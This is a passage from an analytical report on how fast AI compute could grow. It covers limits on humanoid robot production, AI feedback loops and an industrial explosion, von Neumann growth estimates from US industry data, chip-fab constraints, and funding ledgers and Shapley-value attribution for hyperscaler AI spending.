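| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | about 3.5 years |

The humanoid trend starts from a tiny base, and going from hundreds of robots to thousands is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. Denain and Rivière also note that most customers buy humanoids for research or marketing, because the robots cannot yet do much useful work. The trend is therefore weak evidence of how quickly factories would buy them. Robotic arms already do productive work in many factories, but their output has been growing slowly.

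To find out what would limit production, Denain and Rivière listed the parts in each type of robot and divided the world's yearly output of each part by the number a robot needs:

largest possible robot output = world output of a part ÷ number of that part per robot

Precision reducers set the lowest limit on how many humanoid robots can be built. A reducer sits between a motor and a joint and turns fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. Planetary reducers are one of the main types. The world makes about 3 million of them a year, and a humanoid in this estimate needs six, so there are enough for 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times the 2025 output. Cycloidal reducers, another type, give the same limit, with 2 million made a year and four needed per robot.

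If humanoid output kept doubling every six months, it would reach this limit in about two and a half years. In practice the limit is lower today, because the calculation assumes every reducer goes to humanoids. Designs with complex hands could also need three times as many reducers. But reducer makers can expand production, since reducers don't require clean rooms or nanometre precision. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030.

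They also estimated how fast production could grow if robots suddenly became useful for most manual work. In the historical cases they consider most comparable, such as US fighter aircraft in the Second World War, a surge in demand multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. If the same happened to humanoid robots from the end of 2027, production would reach 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030. This range excludes two of their cases, one at each extreme. The growth factor rose more than fourfold for US synthetic rubber and by only about a fifth for small attack drones.

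Factory construction times and the supply of parts would probably keep output below that range. A new robot factory takes 6 to 9 months to build in China if cost is not a constraint, and usually two years or more elsewhere. Denain and Rivière account for these construction times and the supply of reducers, and consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5 to 10 million plausible. Making 10 million a year would take about 40,000 construction workers and 40,000 to 120,000 factory staff.

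The estimate of factory space is less certain. Denain and Rivière assume that one US plant, Agility's RoboFab, reaches 60% of its target of 10,000 robots a year, but it currently makes 150 to 500. Car factories produce about as many vehicles per square foot as they assume for humanoids, which makes the assumption more believable for a mature industry. Their projections leave out the use of robots to help build more robots, which could speed up production after the first few waves.

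The chip industry employs few people compared with the whole economy, so it would need only a small share of these robots. At the current reducer limit, factories could make about 20 robots a year for every technician at TSMC. In fabs, the robots' limited skills are therefore a bigger obstacle today than the number that could be made.

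## How fast could compute grow if machines did all the work of producing it?

If machines did all the work, the industrial economy could double in size about every one to two years, according to calculations that assume no better technology beyond the automation itself. Chip-making would probably grow more slowly at first, because fabs take unusually long to build and bring to full output. Both rates would be slower than the recent growth of the AI compute stock, which tripled in 2025. But AI already uses almost all of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, so further growth in compute depends increasingly on new factories. Full automation could let companies keep building them without finding more workers.

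### Three feedback loops

AI could speed up its own progress by helping to produce better software or more compute, which would make AI more capable. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, distinguishes three such loops in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). The delays and odds below come from that paper, and the odds are for each loop on its own.

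| Loop | What AI does | Main delay | Chance that progress keeps accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves algorithms and training data | About three months to train a new model | about 50% |
| Chip technology | Designs better chips and manufacturing processes | Many months to change the fabs and produce new chips | about 65% |
| Chip production | Builds and runs more chip factories | Years to build new fabs | about 80% |

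Better software lets the same chips do more work but adds no H100-equivalents. Better chip technology lets existing fabs produce more H100-equivalents, and the production loop adds fabs.

Forethought expects the production loop to start last. Software work happens entirely on computers, and AI labs can record their own staff doing it. Chip researchers work at other companies and often pass on their skills in person, so labs would find it harder to collect training data from them. Chip production also requires physical work at every step, from mining to running the fab, and robotics has progressed more slowly than other areas of AI. Even if AI could do all these jobs tomorrow, the first extra fab would take years to arrive, while better software would take months.

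A loop accelerates if doubling the input more than doubles the output. For software, Forethought cites a central estimate of 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of research effort, so twice the effort would give about 2.3 times the output. For chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories in the same time, so the growth rate stays constant even if robots never improve, and any improvement raises it. Scarce raw materials could weaken this loop. Forethought calls its odds very rough, and they leave out regulation and conflict.

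Forethought estimates that chip production could grow about 100,000-fold before reaching the limits of energy capture on Earth. At one doubling a year, that growth would take about 17 years.

### The industrial explosion and its one-year doubling

An industrial explosion is rapid growth in physical production once robots can build more robots and factories. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) divides it into three stages:

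1. AI directs human workers, for example through phones with cameras, and improves how factories run.
2. Robots replace the workers and build more robots and factories.
3. Extremely small machines do the building. They might double in number within days or weeks, by analogy with fruit flies and rats.

Forethought estimates that the first stage could raise physical output about tenfold. It multiplies a twofold gain from more productive workers, a threefold gain from better-run companies and a twofold gain from office workers moving into manual jobs. A tenfold gain isn't plausible for leading chip fabs, which are already highly automated and running near full capacity, but it is more plausible for construction sites and server plants.

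The one-year doubling applies to the start of the second stage, and Forethought estimates it in two ways. One method calculates how quickly factories produce enough value to pay for more factories. In 2022, US manufacturing added about $0.48 of value for every dollar of its physical capital. If all of that value went into new capital, the stock would double in about two years. Labour costs would lengthen the doubling time, but Forethought expects that running factories day and night would shorten it by more. It then assumes that better management by AI could make the doubling two to four times faster, which brings the estimate to a year or less.

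The other method estimates how long a humanoid robot takes to pay for itself. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. If a robot works three times as many hours and gets twice as much done per hour, its work is worth $240,000 a year, so a $100,000 robot pays for itself in five months. But robot makers would need new factories, which would cost more to build quickly, and they would have to recover that cost in a year or two instead of about ten. Forethought therefore lengthens the estimate to one to two years, then reduces it to about one year because AI would also replace expensive human planning and design.

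Both methods depend as much on adjustments as on data. The manufacturing figures alone give a doubling time of two years, and nobody has measured how much AI management would shorten it. The robot calculation uses today's wages for all the work, but wages for manual work would probably fall once millions of robots were competing for it. Forethought trusts the robot calculation less and describes the whole analysis as a rough research note. For comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

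Growth would speed up if robots became cheaper to make. Based on how costs have fallen in other industries, Forethought expects the number of robots to double one to five times before their growth rate doubles.

### The von Neumann growth rate

The von Neumann growth rate is the fastest an economy can grow with given production methods if it reinvests all its output. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate it.

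Imagine an economy that makes only machines, and whose machines need no workers. Producing $1 of new machines a year takes $2.50 of existing machines, and 10% of the machines wear out each year. If the economy starts with $250 of machines, it makes $100 of new ones in a year. Of these, $25 replace worn-out machines and $75 are extra, so the stock grows by 30%:

growth rate = 1 ÷ (capital per dollar of yearly output) − depreciation = 1 ÷ 2.5 − 0.10 = 0.30

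At 30% growth a year, the stock doubles in about 2.6 years (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.3). If the machines ran twice as many hours without wearing out faster, $1.25 of machines could make $1 of new ones each year. The stock would then grow 70% a year and double in about 1.3 years.

A real economy makes many goods that depend on one another. Steel mills need machines, for instance, and machine makers need steel. For each good, the following must hold:

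output = amount used up in production + replacement of worn-out equipment + new equipment

Economists write this for all industries at once as:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the output of every industry. For each dollar of an industry's output, A gives the materials and services it uses up, D gives the equipment it must replace, and B gives the equipment it must own. The von Neumann rate is the value of g that balances the equation when every industry grows at the same rate. In the one-good economy, A is 0, D is 0.25 and B is 2.5, so 1 = 0.25 + 2.5g and g is again 0.30.

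An economy can reach this rate only when its industries have the right relative sizes. An economy with many restaurants and few machine-tool factories has to expand its machine-tool factories first.

### What data on 398 US industries imply

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, calculated the von Neumann rate for the United States in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He used tables of what each of 398 industries buys from the others, along with government data on how much equipment industries own and how fast it wears out. The tables are from 2017, the most recent year available at this level of detail.

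Binder's calculation replaces every worker with machines. A robot body costs $30,000 and does the physical work of about four full-time employees, because it runs around the clock. An eight-chip server, including its share of the data centre, costs $425,000 and does the cognitive work of about 130 people. Binder used four benchmarks for how intensively factories use their equipment, based mainly on a government survey of plant capacity. The table shows how many years the economy would take to double. The last two columns are calculated from his growth rates.

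| Use of equipment | Free labour | With the cost of robots and computers | With mining, energy and construction delays added | With some output consumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current: as factories operate today | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Full production: no idle machines during existing shifts | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Emergency: around the clock, with normal maintenance stops | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
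| 168 hours a week: no stops at all | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.7 | 1.2 |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two rows. The emergency row seems the safer guide, because machines that run harder also need more repairs.

The need for robots and computers hardly slows growth because producing them takes up a small part of the fastest-growing economy. Robot manufacturing would be 1.4% of output and data centres 0.5%, while machinery would rise from 1.1% to 17.1%. If robot bodies cost ten times as much and replacing a worker took ten times as much computing, the doubling time at current equipment use would rise from 1.2 to 2.1 years. But that test doesn't cover the full uncertainty about computing, because Binder's figure for replacing a worker comes from an estimate of the computing needed to match a human brain, and plausible estimates span a factor of 10,000.

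The result does not depend on US data alone. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries, using less detailed tables. The doubling times ranged from 1.0 year in France to 1.8 years in Germany, excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data look unreliable.

The calculation leaves out the time an economy needs to change its mix of industries. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates from a simpler 71-industry model that US electricity generation would take about four years to double after full automation and two more to double again. Electricity generation is slow to expand because it is already a large industry and needs a lot of equipment.

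It also leaves out improvements in production. In Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that redesigned production could double the economy in four to eight months. Companies could do without offices, build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and return to older methods that used more labour and fewer machines. This range is much less certain than the one-year figure. For example, the limits on how far companies could cut the cost of each type of equipment are an AI model's engineering estimates and aren't based on measurements.

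Research by AI could make growth accelerate further. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* explains that in standard growth models, a larger automated economy also produces more ideas, which raise output from the same equipment. It adds that bottlenecks other than labour may be limiting growth today, in which case automation would help less than these models predict.

Binder's results also depend on machines being able to do all the work. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. The criticism is fair, because the tables describe what factories use and contain no information about whether robots can learn to run them.

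### Does the economy-wide rate hold for chip-making?

In Binder's fastest-growing economy, chip-making grows at the same rate as everything else. The model assumes this is possible, but its data on AI chips are weak. The tables describe US production in 2017, before chipmakers used EUV machines in volume. They also treat the United States as a closed economy, although it imports most of its AI chips from Taiwan and its EUV machines from the Netherlands.

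The equipment data are even coarser. The government reports equipment for only about 70 broad industries, so Binder gives every detailed industry the average of its broad group. A chip fab is therefore assumed to have the same equipment per dollar of output as the rest of the electronics industry. Correcting this would barely change the economy-wide rate, because data centres are such a small part of the total, but the doubling time could be badly wrong for AI chips.

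ASML's output would have to grow much faster than planned to match a yearly doubling. Starting from about 65 EUV machines in 2026, it would need to make 130 in 2027 and 260 in 2028. It plans to make about 85 in 2027 and possibly 110 in 2028. At that growth rate, about 30% a year, output doubles in about 2.6 years.

ASML bases these plans on the orders it expects and on suppliers that still depend on human workers, so the plans are not a physical limit. Expectations for output have also risen quickly. In March 2026, Wallstreetcn (2026) reported that SemiAnalysis's founder thought output of fewer than 100 machines a year could limit AI compute after 2028. By July, ASML was already considering more than that.

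An engineer at a US Samsung fab is more pessimistic. In *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, he defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that does all office work at ten times human speed. He estimates that if it arrived tomorrow along with capable humanoid robots, the world's capacity for advanced chips would grow 17–18% a year over the next two to three years, compared with 14% otherwise. At those rates, capacity would double in a little over four years instead of a little over five.

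His main reason is that physical processes take up much of the time in chip-making. Assembling an EUV machine takes four to five months, or seven to nine including its installation in a fab. A leading-edge fab takes two to four years to build, and a wafer can take months to pass through it.

The estimate is more convincing for the next few years than for the long run. Robots that arrived tomorrow could do little to raise chip output before 2029, because any fab they started would take years to open. After that, extra fabs and tool factories could raise the growth rate by much more than a few percentage points. The engineer's starting rate also looks low, since advanced wafer production grew about 30% in 2025, according to Epoch AI's data. He calls the 20–30% improvement ultimately a guess.

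Long delays do more than postpone growth. In Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder gives a simple formula for an economy in which new equipment starts work only after a delay:

growth rate = rate without delay × e^(−growth rate × delay)

The growth rate appears on both sides of the formula because a delay reduces growth more in a fast-growing economy. By the time equipment ordered today starts work, the economy has grown, so the equipment adds a smaller percentage to it. The table shows the growth rates the formula gives for Binder's emergency rate of 0.79 a year and for twice that rate.

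| Delay | Doubling time at 0.79 a year | Doubling time if equipment were twice as productive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 years | 0.4 years |
| 1 year | 1.4 years | 0.9 years |
| 2 years | 1.9 years | 1.3 years |
| 3 years | 2.2 years | 1.6 years |

Making equipment twice as productive halves the doubling time if there is no delay, but shortens it by only 28% if there is a three-year delay. Better management by AI would therefore help less in chip-making than in industries that can build quickly.

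A fab's owner buys the materials and tools gradually during construction, so on average they sit unused for about half the construction time. For a fab that takes three years to build, that is a delay of about 1.5 years. Bringing the fab to full output can add as much as a year, for a total of 1.5 to 2.5 years. If the whole chip supply chain had similar delays and otherwise matched Binder's economy, production would double about every two years. This estimate is rough, but it accounts for the unusually slow construction in chip-making.

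Chips would probably keep improving as well. If production doubled every two years and each unit of production provided 30% more computation every year, compute output would grow about 1.8-fold a year. If production doubled every year, compute output would grow 2.6-fold a year, about as fast as AI chip sales have grown since 2024. Full automation might therefore sustain the recent growth of compute for longer without making it much faster.

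The difference between these rates compounds over a decade. *Terafab*, by a former EUV engineer at ASML, discusses Elon Musk's claim that the chip industry makes only about 2% of what his companies will need. The engineer doubts that the 50-fold expansion this implies is practical. It would take less than six years if production doubled every year, but about 15 years at ASML's planned growth of 30% a year.

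### Could robots do all of the work?

Today's robots are not reliable enough for many factory jobs, as Nvidia and Foxconn's tests on server trays showed. Binder argues that robots are limited by their control rather than their machinery. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons have operated with them. An AI that could do every job people do remotely should be able to control such machines too. Factories could also adapt tasks to robots, for instance by attaching a tool directly to a robot's arm so that it doesn't need a hand.

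Remote manipulators show that machines can do skilled work, but not that they can do it cheaply. As Binder acknowledges, using them made sense only where a person could not be present. Fabs also need far greater reliability than most workplaces. The Samsung engineer describes a robot that mistakes one seal for a very similar one and causes enormous losses. He expects fabs to test robots for months before trusting them with repairs. If the robots eventually passed, these tests would only delay automation.

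Some tasks might remain beyond robots for much longer. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because the people who used to do the other 19 could switch to that one. This argument works for tasks people can learn quickly. Entry-level fab training takes as little as eight to ten weeks, but a full technician's qualification takes about two years. If the remaining task required a specialist with ten years' experience, the freed workers could not gain that experience soon enough.

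### Knowledge that exists only in factories

Chipmakers learn much of what they know by running test wafers and seeing what goes wrong. A leading-edge process has thousands of steps, and a change at step 50 might cause a defect at step 350. AI can analyse the results faster, but the Samsung engineer says it cannot predict them well enough to replace the test wafers.

Suppose a wafer takes 90 days to pass through the fab and engineers need 30 days to analyse the result. They can complete about three rounds of testing a year, one after another. If AI cut the analysis to one day, they could complete about four, so engineers would learn only about a third faster with analysis that was 30 times faster. Fabs can run different tests at the same time, but a test that depends on an earlier result still has to wait for it.

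This limits new manufacturing processes more than copies of existing ones. A company that builds another fab for a process it has mastered can reuse most of the settings from the first. AI could therefore help expand chip production before it could develop new processes, as long as TSMC and its suppliers gave it access to their data.

### Permits and construction time

Governments could refuse permits for automated factories, power plants or mines. Binder accepts that regulation would slow growth but thinks stopping it would be very hard. A state or country that allowed robot factories would quickly become richer and more powerful, so others would feel pressure to follow.

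That reply is weaker for chips than for robots. Many countries could make robots, but only ASML makes EUV machines, so the Dutch government could block exports to any country that wanted to build an automated leading-edge fab. The United States has already cut Huawei off from TSMC. A few governments could therefore restrict advanced chip-making worldwide as long as no other country could make the tools.

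Construction could become faster. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, and Binder thinks robot crews working around the clock could finish industrial buildings in three to six months. Average delays of six months for buildings and about one month for equipment lower his emergency growth rate only from 0.79 to 0.66 a year. A two-year delay for buildings would lower it to 0.48.

A car factory is an optimistic comparison for a fab, which needs extremely clean air and hundreds or thousands of specialised tools. Some steps in construction would also take just as long if robots worked through the night. Concrete often takes about a month to reach full strength, and some equipment needs weeks or months of testing to reveal faults that appear only with time.

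### Raw materials and energy

Mining would become more expensive as companies used up the best deposits. Declining ore quality matters most for copper. Mined ore has fallen from an average of about 2% copper in 1900 to 0.5% today, so miners must process four times as much rock for the same amount of metal. But Binder estimates that realistic increases in metal mining costs would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year. Mining is a small part of the economy, and manufacturers could replace copper with aluminium for most electrical purposes.

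Energy is a more serious constraint. Building enough equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil, and burning enough coal to replace it would badly damage the climate. If the economy ran on nuclear power instead, its growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.50 a year, so it would double every 1.4 years. With solar power and four hours of battery storage, it would double every 1.5 years. Growth on solar power would probably be slower than this, because four hours of storage would not keep factories running through the night.

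### Owners who would not reinvest everything

The von Neumann rate applies only if owners reinvest all their output, but people currently consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces. Binder estimates that an automated economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months. He expects owners to reinvest more than that, because those who didn't would soon fall behind. Suppose two countries start with the same output and could each grow at a rate of 0.80 a year by reinvesting all of it. If one does so and the other reinvests only half, the first will have more than twice the output of the second after two years.

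The 20-month figure appears to leave out construction delays. In Binder's longer study, the doubling time with both delays and consumption is 2.2 years at emergency use. The result also depends on whether people consume half of all output or half of what is left after replacing worn-out machines. In the one-good economy, machines worth $250 produce $100 a year, and $25 of that goes to replacement. If people consumed half of the $100, $25 would remain for new machines, and growth would fall from 30% to 10%. If they consumed half of the $75 left after replacement, growth would fall to 15%.

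Making AI chips can slow industrial growth, depending on how the chips are used. Chips that control factory robots help produce more equipment, but chips that answer customers' questions do not, so their output would count as consumption in the model. A country that devoted much of its industry to chips of the second kind would have more compute at first but fewer factories for making chips later.

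Foundries partly decide how much to reinvest in chip-making, and they are cautious mainly because demand could collapse, a risk that robots would not remove. TSMC would double its capacity every year or two only if it believed customers would keep buying twice as many wafers each time.

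## How can each driver's share be estimated?

The most direct method is to add up the money from each source. AI revenue paid for at most about 10% of what the five hyperscalers spent on AI equipment and buildings in 2025, and it will probably pay for 6–17% in 2026. Speculative capital pays for the rest. Manufacturing automation provides no funding, so its share has to be estimated from the money and time it saves. It probably accounts for no more than about 5% of a year's growth in compute.

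Adding up the money shows who paid, but not how much less compute there would be if they hadn't. Two other methods are meant to estimate that difference, but both require much more guesswork.

### The funding ledger

A funding ledger matches what companies spent on compute in a year with the sources of the money. It takes five steps:

1. Choose the companies and the year, and take every figure from that period.
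2. Cancel out payments between the chosen companies.
3. Subtract running costs from AI revenue to find how much was available for new compute.
4. Add the external finance that the companies spent.
5. Attribute the remainder to the profits of other businesses, including past savings.

Amazon is a useful example because it publishes most of the figures. Its operations brought in $168.3 billion in the year to September 2026, and its net capex was $210.7 billion (熊, *亞馬遜AI資本開支年飆82%！ Q3自由現金流轉負 盤後曾瀉逾一成*, 2026). Amazon said in July that its AI cloud business was earning more than $25 billion a year (Mint, *Amazon's cloud business grows 39%, but $42 billion in cash flows out*, 2026).

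| Source of money for Amazon's capex | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI cloud revenue | about $25 billion | 12% |
| Other businesses | about $143 billion | 68% |
| External finance or savings | $42.4 billion | 20% |

The AI share is probably too high, because $25 billion is a run rate from late in the period and the table doesn't subtract running costs. Amazon's chip business also has a run rate above $25 billion, but adding it would probably count much of the same revenue twice. Amazon doesn't plan to make its chips more broadly available until late 2027, so most of its chip revenue probably comes through its own cloud.

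A ledger can be badly wrong if it mixes figures from different periods. CNA's *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026) reports the $42.4 billion shortfall over 12 months alongside capex of $77.3 billion over three months. Dividing the shortfall by that capex would suggest that Amazon needed outside money or savings for 55% of its capex, when the true figure is 20%.

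### The ledger for 2025 and 2026

Amazon's ledger cannot show where its customers got their money. Anthropic, for instance, pays Amazon partly from Claude sales and partly from investors' money. The ledger below therefore treats OpenAI, Anthropic and the five hyperscalers as one business and counts only money from outside the group.

Estimating the spending side requires a figure for AI capex. Carpinelli and colleagues found that most forecasts for large technology companies' AI capex in 2025 were between $300 billion and $350 billion. Counting three-quarters of the five hyperscalers' total capex as AI capex gives $330 billion for 2025 and $579 billion for 2026. The implied 2026 total of about $772 billion looks sound, since Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts the combined company guidance for the four hyperscalers other than Oracle at $720–740 billion.

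OpenAI had almost no revenue left for compute in 2025 after its other costs. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, reports from leaked audited accounts that OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, including $17.2 billion charged by Microsoft. The other $16.8 billion exceeded its revenue. Anthropic was in a similar position, with revenue of $4.6 billion and roughly $6 billion of costs other than compute.

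The labs pool revenue and investment, so the ledger includes a low and a high estimate of how much revenue was available for compute in 2025. The low estimate is zero, which assumes that revenue pays for everything else first. The high estimate is the full $17.7 billion, which assumes that revenue pays for compute first and investors cover the other costs.

In 2026, Anthropic's revenue covers its compute bill of about $31 billion on either assumption. OpenAI should earn about $35 billion. The high assumption counts all of that as available for compute, while the low assumption leaves about $6 billion if OpenAI's third-quarter proportions hold all year. Together, the two labs would pay for $37 billion to $66 billion of compute from revenue.

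The hyperscalers also sell AI to other customers. Microsoft's AI business had revenue of more than $37 billion a year in early 2026. Subtracting what it charged OpenAI in 2025 leaves about $20 billion, or less if OpenAI's bill has grown. The high estimate uses that $20 billion for 2025 and $50 billion for 2026, a guess that also allows for Amazon and Google.

The last deduction is the cost of running the data centres. Carpinelli and colleagues put it at about $190,000 a year for a server rack that costs $4.5 million to install, or 4.2% of the installation cost. At that rate, a one-gigawatt campus, which Van Nieuwerburgh estimates costs $41 billion, would cost about $1.7 billion a year to run. That is 13% of the roughly $13 billion that OpenAI paid per gigawatt in 2025. The other 87% could pay for new compute, so AI revenue could fund up to $33 billion of it in 2025 and $32 billion to $100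 billion in 2026.

External finance is harder to estimate. The low estimate counts only the amount by which capex exceeded operating cash flow, which was zero for the group in 2025. For the third quarter of 2026, Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, gives free cash flow of −$33.5 billion at Amazon, −$9.1 billion at Alphabet, −$2.1 billion at Meta and $18.6 billion at Microsoft. The group's capex therefore exceeded its operating cash flow that quarter. Alphabet's $9.1 billion was a shortfall, not a surplus as stated earlier.

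Including about $6 billion for Oracle, the combined third-quarter shortfall was roughly $32 billion. If the fourth quarter is similar and the first half of the year broke even, the shortfall for 2026 will be about $64 billion, or 8% of capex. Combining the companies hides some of the borrowing, because it subtracts Microsoft's surplus from the shortfalls of companies that can't use that money, such as Amazon. Excluding that surplus, the third-quarter shortfall was about $51 billion, or 23% of the group's capex.

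The high estimate counts all the money raised. In 2025 the five sold $108 billion of bonds, equal to 25% of their capex. In 2026 they had sold $277 billion by mid-November, and Alphabet's share sale adds $85 billion, which brings the total to 47% of capex. Finance.ua reports that Meta plans to issue $95 billion of securities with support from the chip companies Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. If Meta completed that sale in 2026, the share would rise to 59%.

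| Source of money for AI capex | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI revenue after running costs | 0–10% | 6–17% |
| External finance | 0–25% | 8–47% |
| Profits of other businesses, including savings | 65–100% | 36–86% |

The table assumes that external finance pays for the same share of AI capex as of other capex. The split between external finance and money from other businesses is very uncertain, but both are speculative capital. Their combined share is at least 90% in 2025 and 83% in 2026, whichever estimate of borrowing is right. The true share is probably higher, because the labs also rent from companies outside the group, such as CoreWeave, and the hyperscalers cannot spend that rent on their own data centres.

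Money raised can also differ greatly from money spent. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time it filed its prospectus and still had $131 billion. Investors had therefore funded only about $10 billion of its spending up to then. Counting the full $141 billion would credit investors with compute that Anthropic had not yet paid for.

### Counting the same dollar twice

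OpenAI's 2025 accounts show how much double counting can change the result. Its customers paid $13.07 billion, and Microsoft charged it $17.2 billion. Counting both as AI revenue would give $30.3 billion, 2.3 times what customers paid. That would raise OpenAI's apparent contribution from 4% to 9% of the group's AI capex, before subtracting any running costs.

Microsoft charged OpenAI more than OpenAI's customers paid. Even if OpenAI had spent nothing on staff, at least $4.1 billion of the charge would have had to come from investors or remain unpaid at year-end. Zitron reports that OpenAI still owed Microsoft $3.64 billion then. Counting the whole charge as AI revenue would mistake investors' money for customer demand.

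Sales through partners can cause the same error on a smaller scale. Suppose a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud company, which keeps $17. Anthropic reports the full $100 as revenue. If the cloud company also reports its $17, adding the two gives $117 of AI revenue from a $100 sale. In accounting terms, reporting the full price treats Anthropic as the "principal" rather than an "agent", and Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* predicted that US regulators would examine that choice.

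### Cash spent or yearly cost?

AI revenue is much larger relative to the yearly cost of the equipment than to the cash spent on it. Using the return formula from the discussion of early investment, with the same assumptions about lifetimes and a 10% return, each dollar of capital costs about 21.5 cents a year. AI capex was about $180 billion in 2024, if three-quarters of that year's total was for AI. Adding the $330 billion from 2025 and half of the $579 billion for 2026 gives about $800 billion of capital. The 2026 figure is halved because purchases made during the year are in use for about half of it on average.

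| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI revenue after running costs | $0–33 billion | $32–100 billion |
| AI capex | $330 billion | $579 billion |
| Revenue as a share of capex | 0–10% | 6–17% |
| Yearly cost of AI capital | $74 billion | $172 billion |
| Revenue as a share of yearly cost | 0–45% | 19–58% |

The range for 2026 falls to 13–41% if equipment lasts three years and rises to 23–71% if it lasts seven. So AI revenue probably doesn't yet cover the yearly cost of the capital already in use, but it covers a much larger share of that cost than of cash spending. If spending stayed at $579 billion a year, the yearly cost would exceed that amount after about five years.

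Dividing up the growth of compute requires counting the full $579 billion rather than the yearly cost, because somebody had to provide the whole sum before the chips could run. The yearly cost is the better measure for judging whether AI investment pays off.

Reported losses are misleading for either purpose. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) puts the company's net loss at $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026. But $72.4 billion of that was a non-cash charge, recorded because Anthropic's rising valuation made its convertible notes and similar securities worth more, according to Financial Express. A ledger based on the net loss would show investors covering an enormous shortfall, even though Anthropic's operations brought in more cash than they used.

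### Removing one driver

The counterfactual method estimates how much growth would be lost if one driver were removed. This estimate can differ greatly from the driver's share in an accounting breakdown of growth.

Sometimes a company with less money would get just as much compute. According to Fitzgerald, Microsoft cut its planned capex by $5 billion in October 2026 because other companies were late in delivering data-centre capacity. If Microsoft had started the year with $5 billion less, it would have received the same capacity.

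The world can also lose less compute than the buyer does, because other customers can buy the chips. Suppose AI revenue provides 17% of spending and then disappears. If the elasticity of supply is 0.5, as it might be over a few months, prices fall and the quantity of chips sold falls by only 6%. If the elasticity is 2, the quantity falls by 12%.

The drivers also affect one another. Lenders pay for data centres partly because AI revenue is growing, and labs can earn that revenue only because investors paid for earlier data centres. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI revenue provides $10 billion of the money for compute and speculative capital $90 billion. If revenue disappeared and half the speculative capital left as a result, $55 billion would be lost. If speculative capital disappeared and the labs then earned half as much because they had fewer chips, $95 billion would be lost. These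 losses add up to $150 billion, although total spending was only $100 billion. The extra $50 billion is counted twice because it depends on both drivers.

Losses can also add up to less than the total. A company that wants to spend $100 billion might have that much in cash and be able to borrow the same amount. Removing either source alone would not reduce its spending, because it could use the other, even though it needs one of them.

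The result also depends on how long the driver is missing. If AI revenue vanished for one quarter, companies could finish most of their data centres with savings and existing loans, but if investors believed the revenue would never return, they would stop paying for new ones. A counterfactual share therefore needs a stated period and an assumption about what investors expect.

### Averaging over every order

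The Shapley value is a way to divide a total among drivers whose contributions overlap. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for sharing out what a group of people gains by cooperating. The calculation adds the drivers one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each driver the average amount that driver adds to the total.

Suppose money alone would add 30 units of compute, automation alone would add none and both together would add 60.

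| Order | Money adds | Automation adds |
|---|---|---|
| Money first | 30 | 30 |
| Automation first | 60 | 0 |
| Average | 45 | 15 |

The Shapley value divides the 30 units that need both drivers equally between them, so money gets 45 units and automation gets 15, which add up to the full 60. The counterfactual method counts those 30 units twice, so it gives 60 for money and 30 for automation, a total of 90.

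For two drivers, the formula is:

money's share = ½ × (money alone) + ½ × (both − automation alone)

Three drivers can be ordered in six ways. The earlier example with invented numbers can be used to compare the methods. Speculative capital provides $75 billion, reinvestment provides $50 billion, and automation cuts the cost of a million H100-equivalents from $50 billion to $40 billion. Together they add 3.125 million H100-equivalents.

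| Driver | Funding ledger | Lost if removed | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speculative capital | 60% | 60% | 54% |
| Reinvestment | 40% | 40% | 36% |
| Automation | 0% | 20% | 10% |
| Total | 100% | 120% | 100% |

All three columns describe the same purchases. Automation's share is zero in the ledger because it provided no money, but positive under the other methods because the same money would have bought less compute without it.

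The drivers' Shapley values always add up to the total, but that doesn't make them accurate. Calculating them for three drivers requires knowing how much compute each of the eight possible combinations of drivers would have produced, and only one combination happened. The method also gives equal weight to every order in which the drivers could be added, including those in which automation comes before anyone has paid for the machines.

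Grouping the drivers differently can also change their shares. In the two-driver example, suppose money consists of a lender's loan and a lab's promise to pay rent, and a data centre needs both. Treating them as separate drivers gives each 25 units and cuts automation's share from 15 to 10, even though the project is the same. Many real projects have this structure, including Anthropic's leased TPU racks, which needed both the lenders' money and Anthropic's promise to pay. Any Shapley share should therefore come with a list of the drivers and the estimate for every combination of them.

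### Why automation has no line in the ledger

Financial accounts record payments, so they don't directly show how much automation contributes. If TSMC buys a robot, the price appears in its capex, but any benefit appears later, as cheaper wafers or a fab that opens earlier. Estimating the robot's value therefore requires comparing production with and without it.

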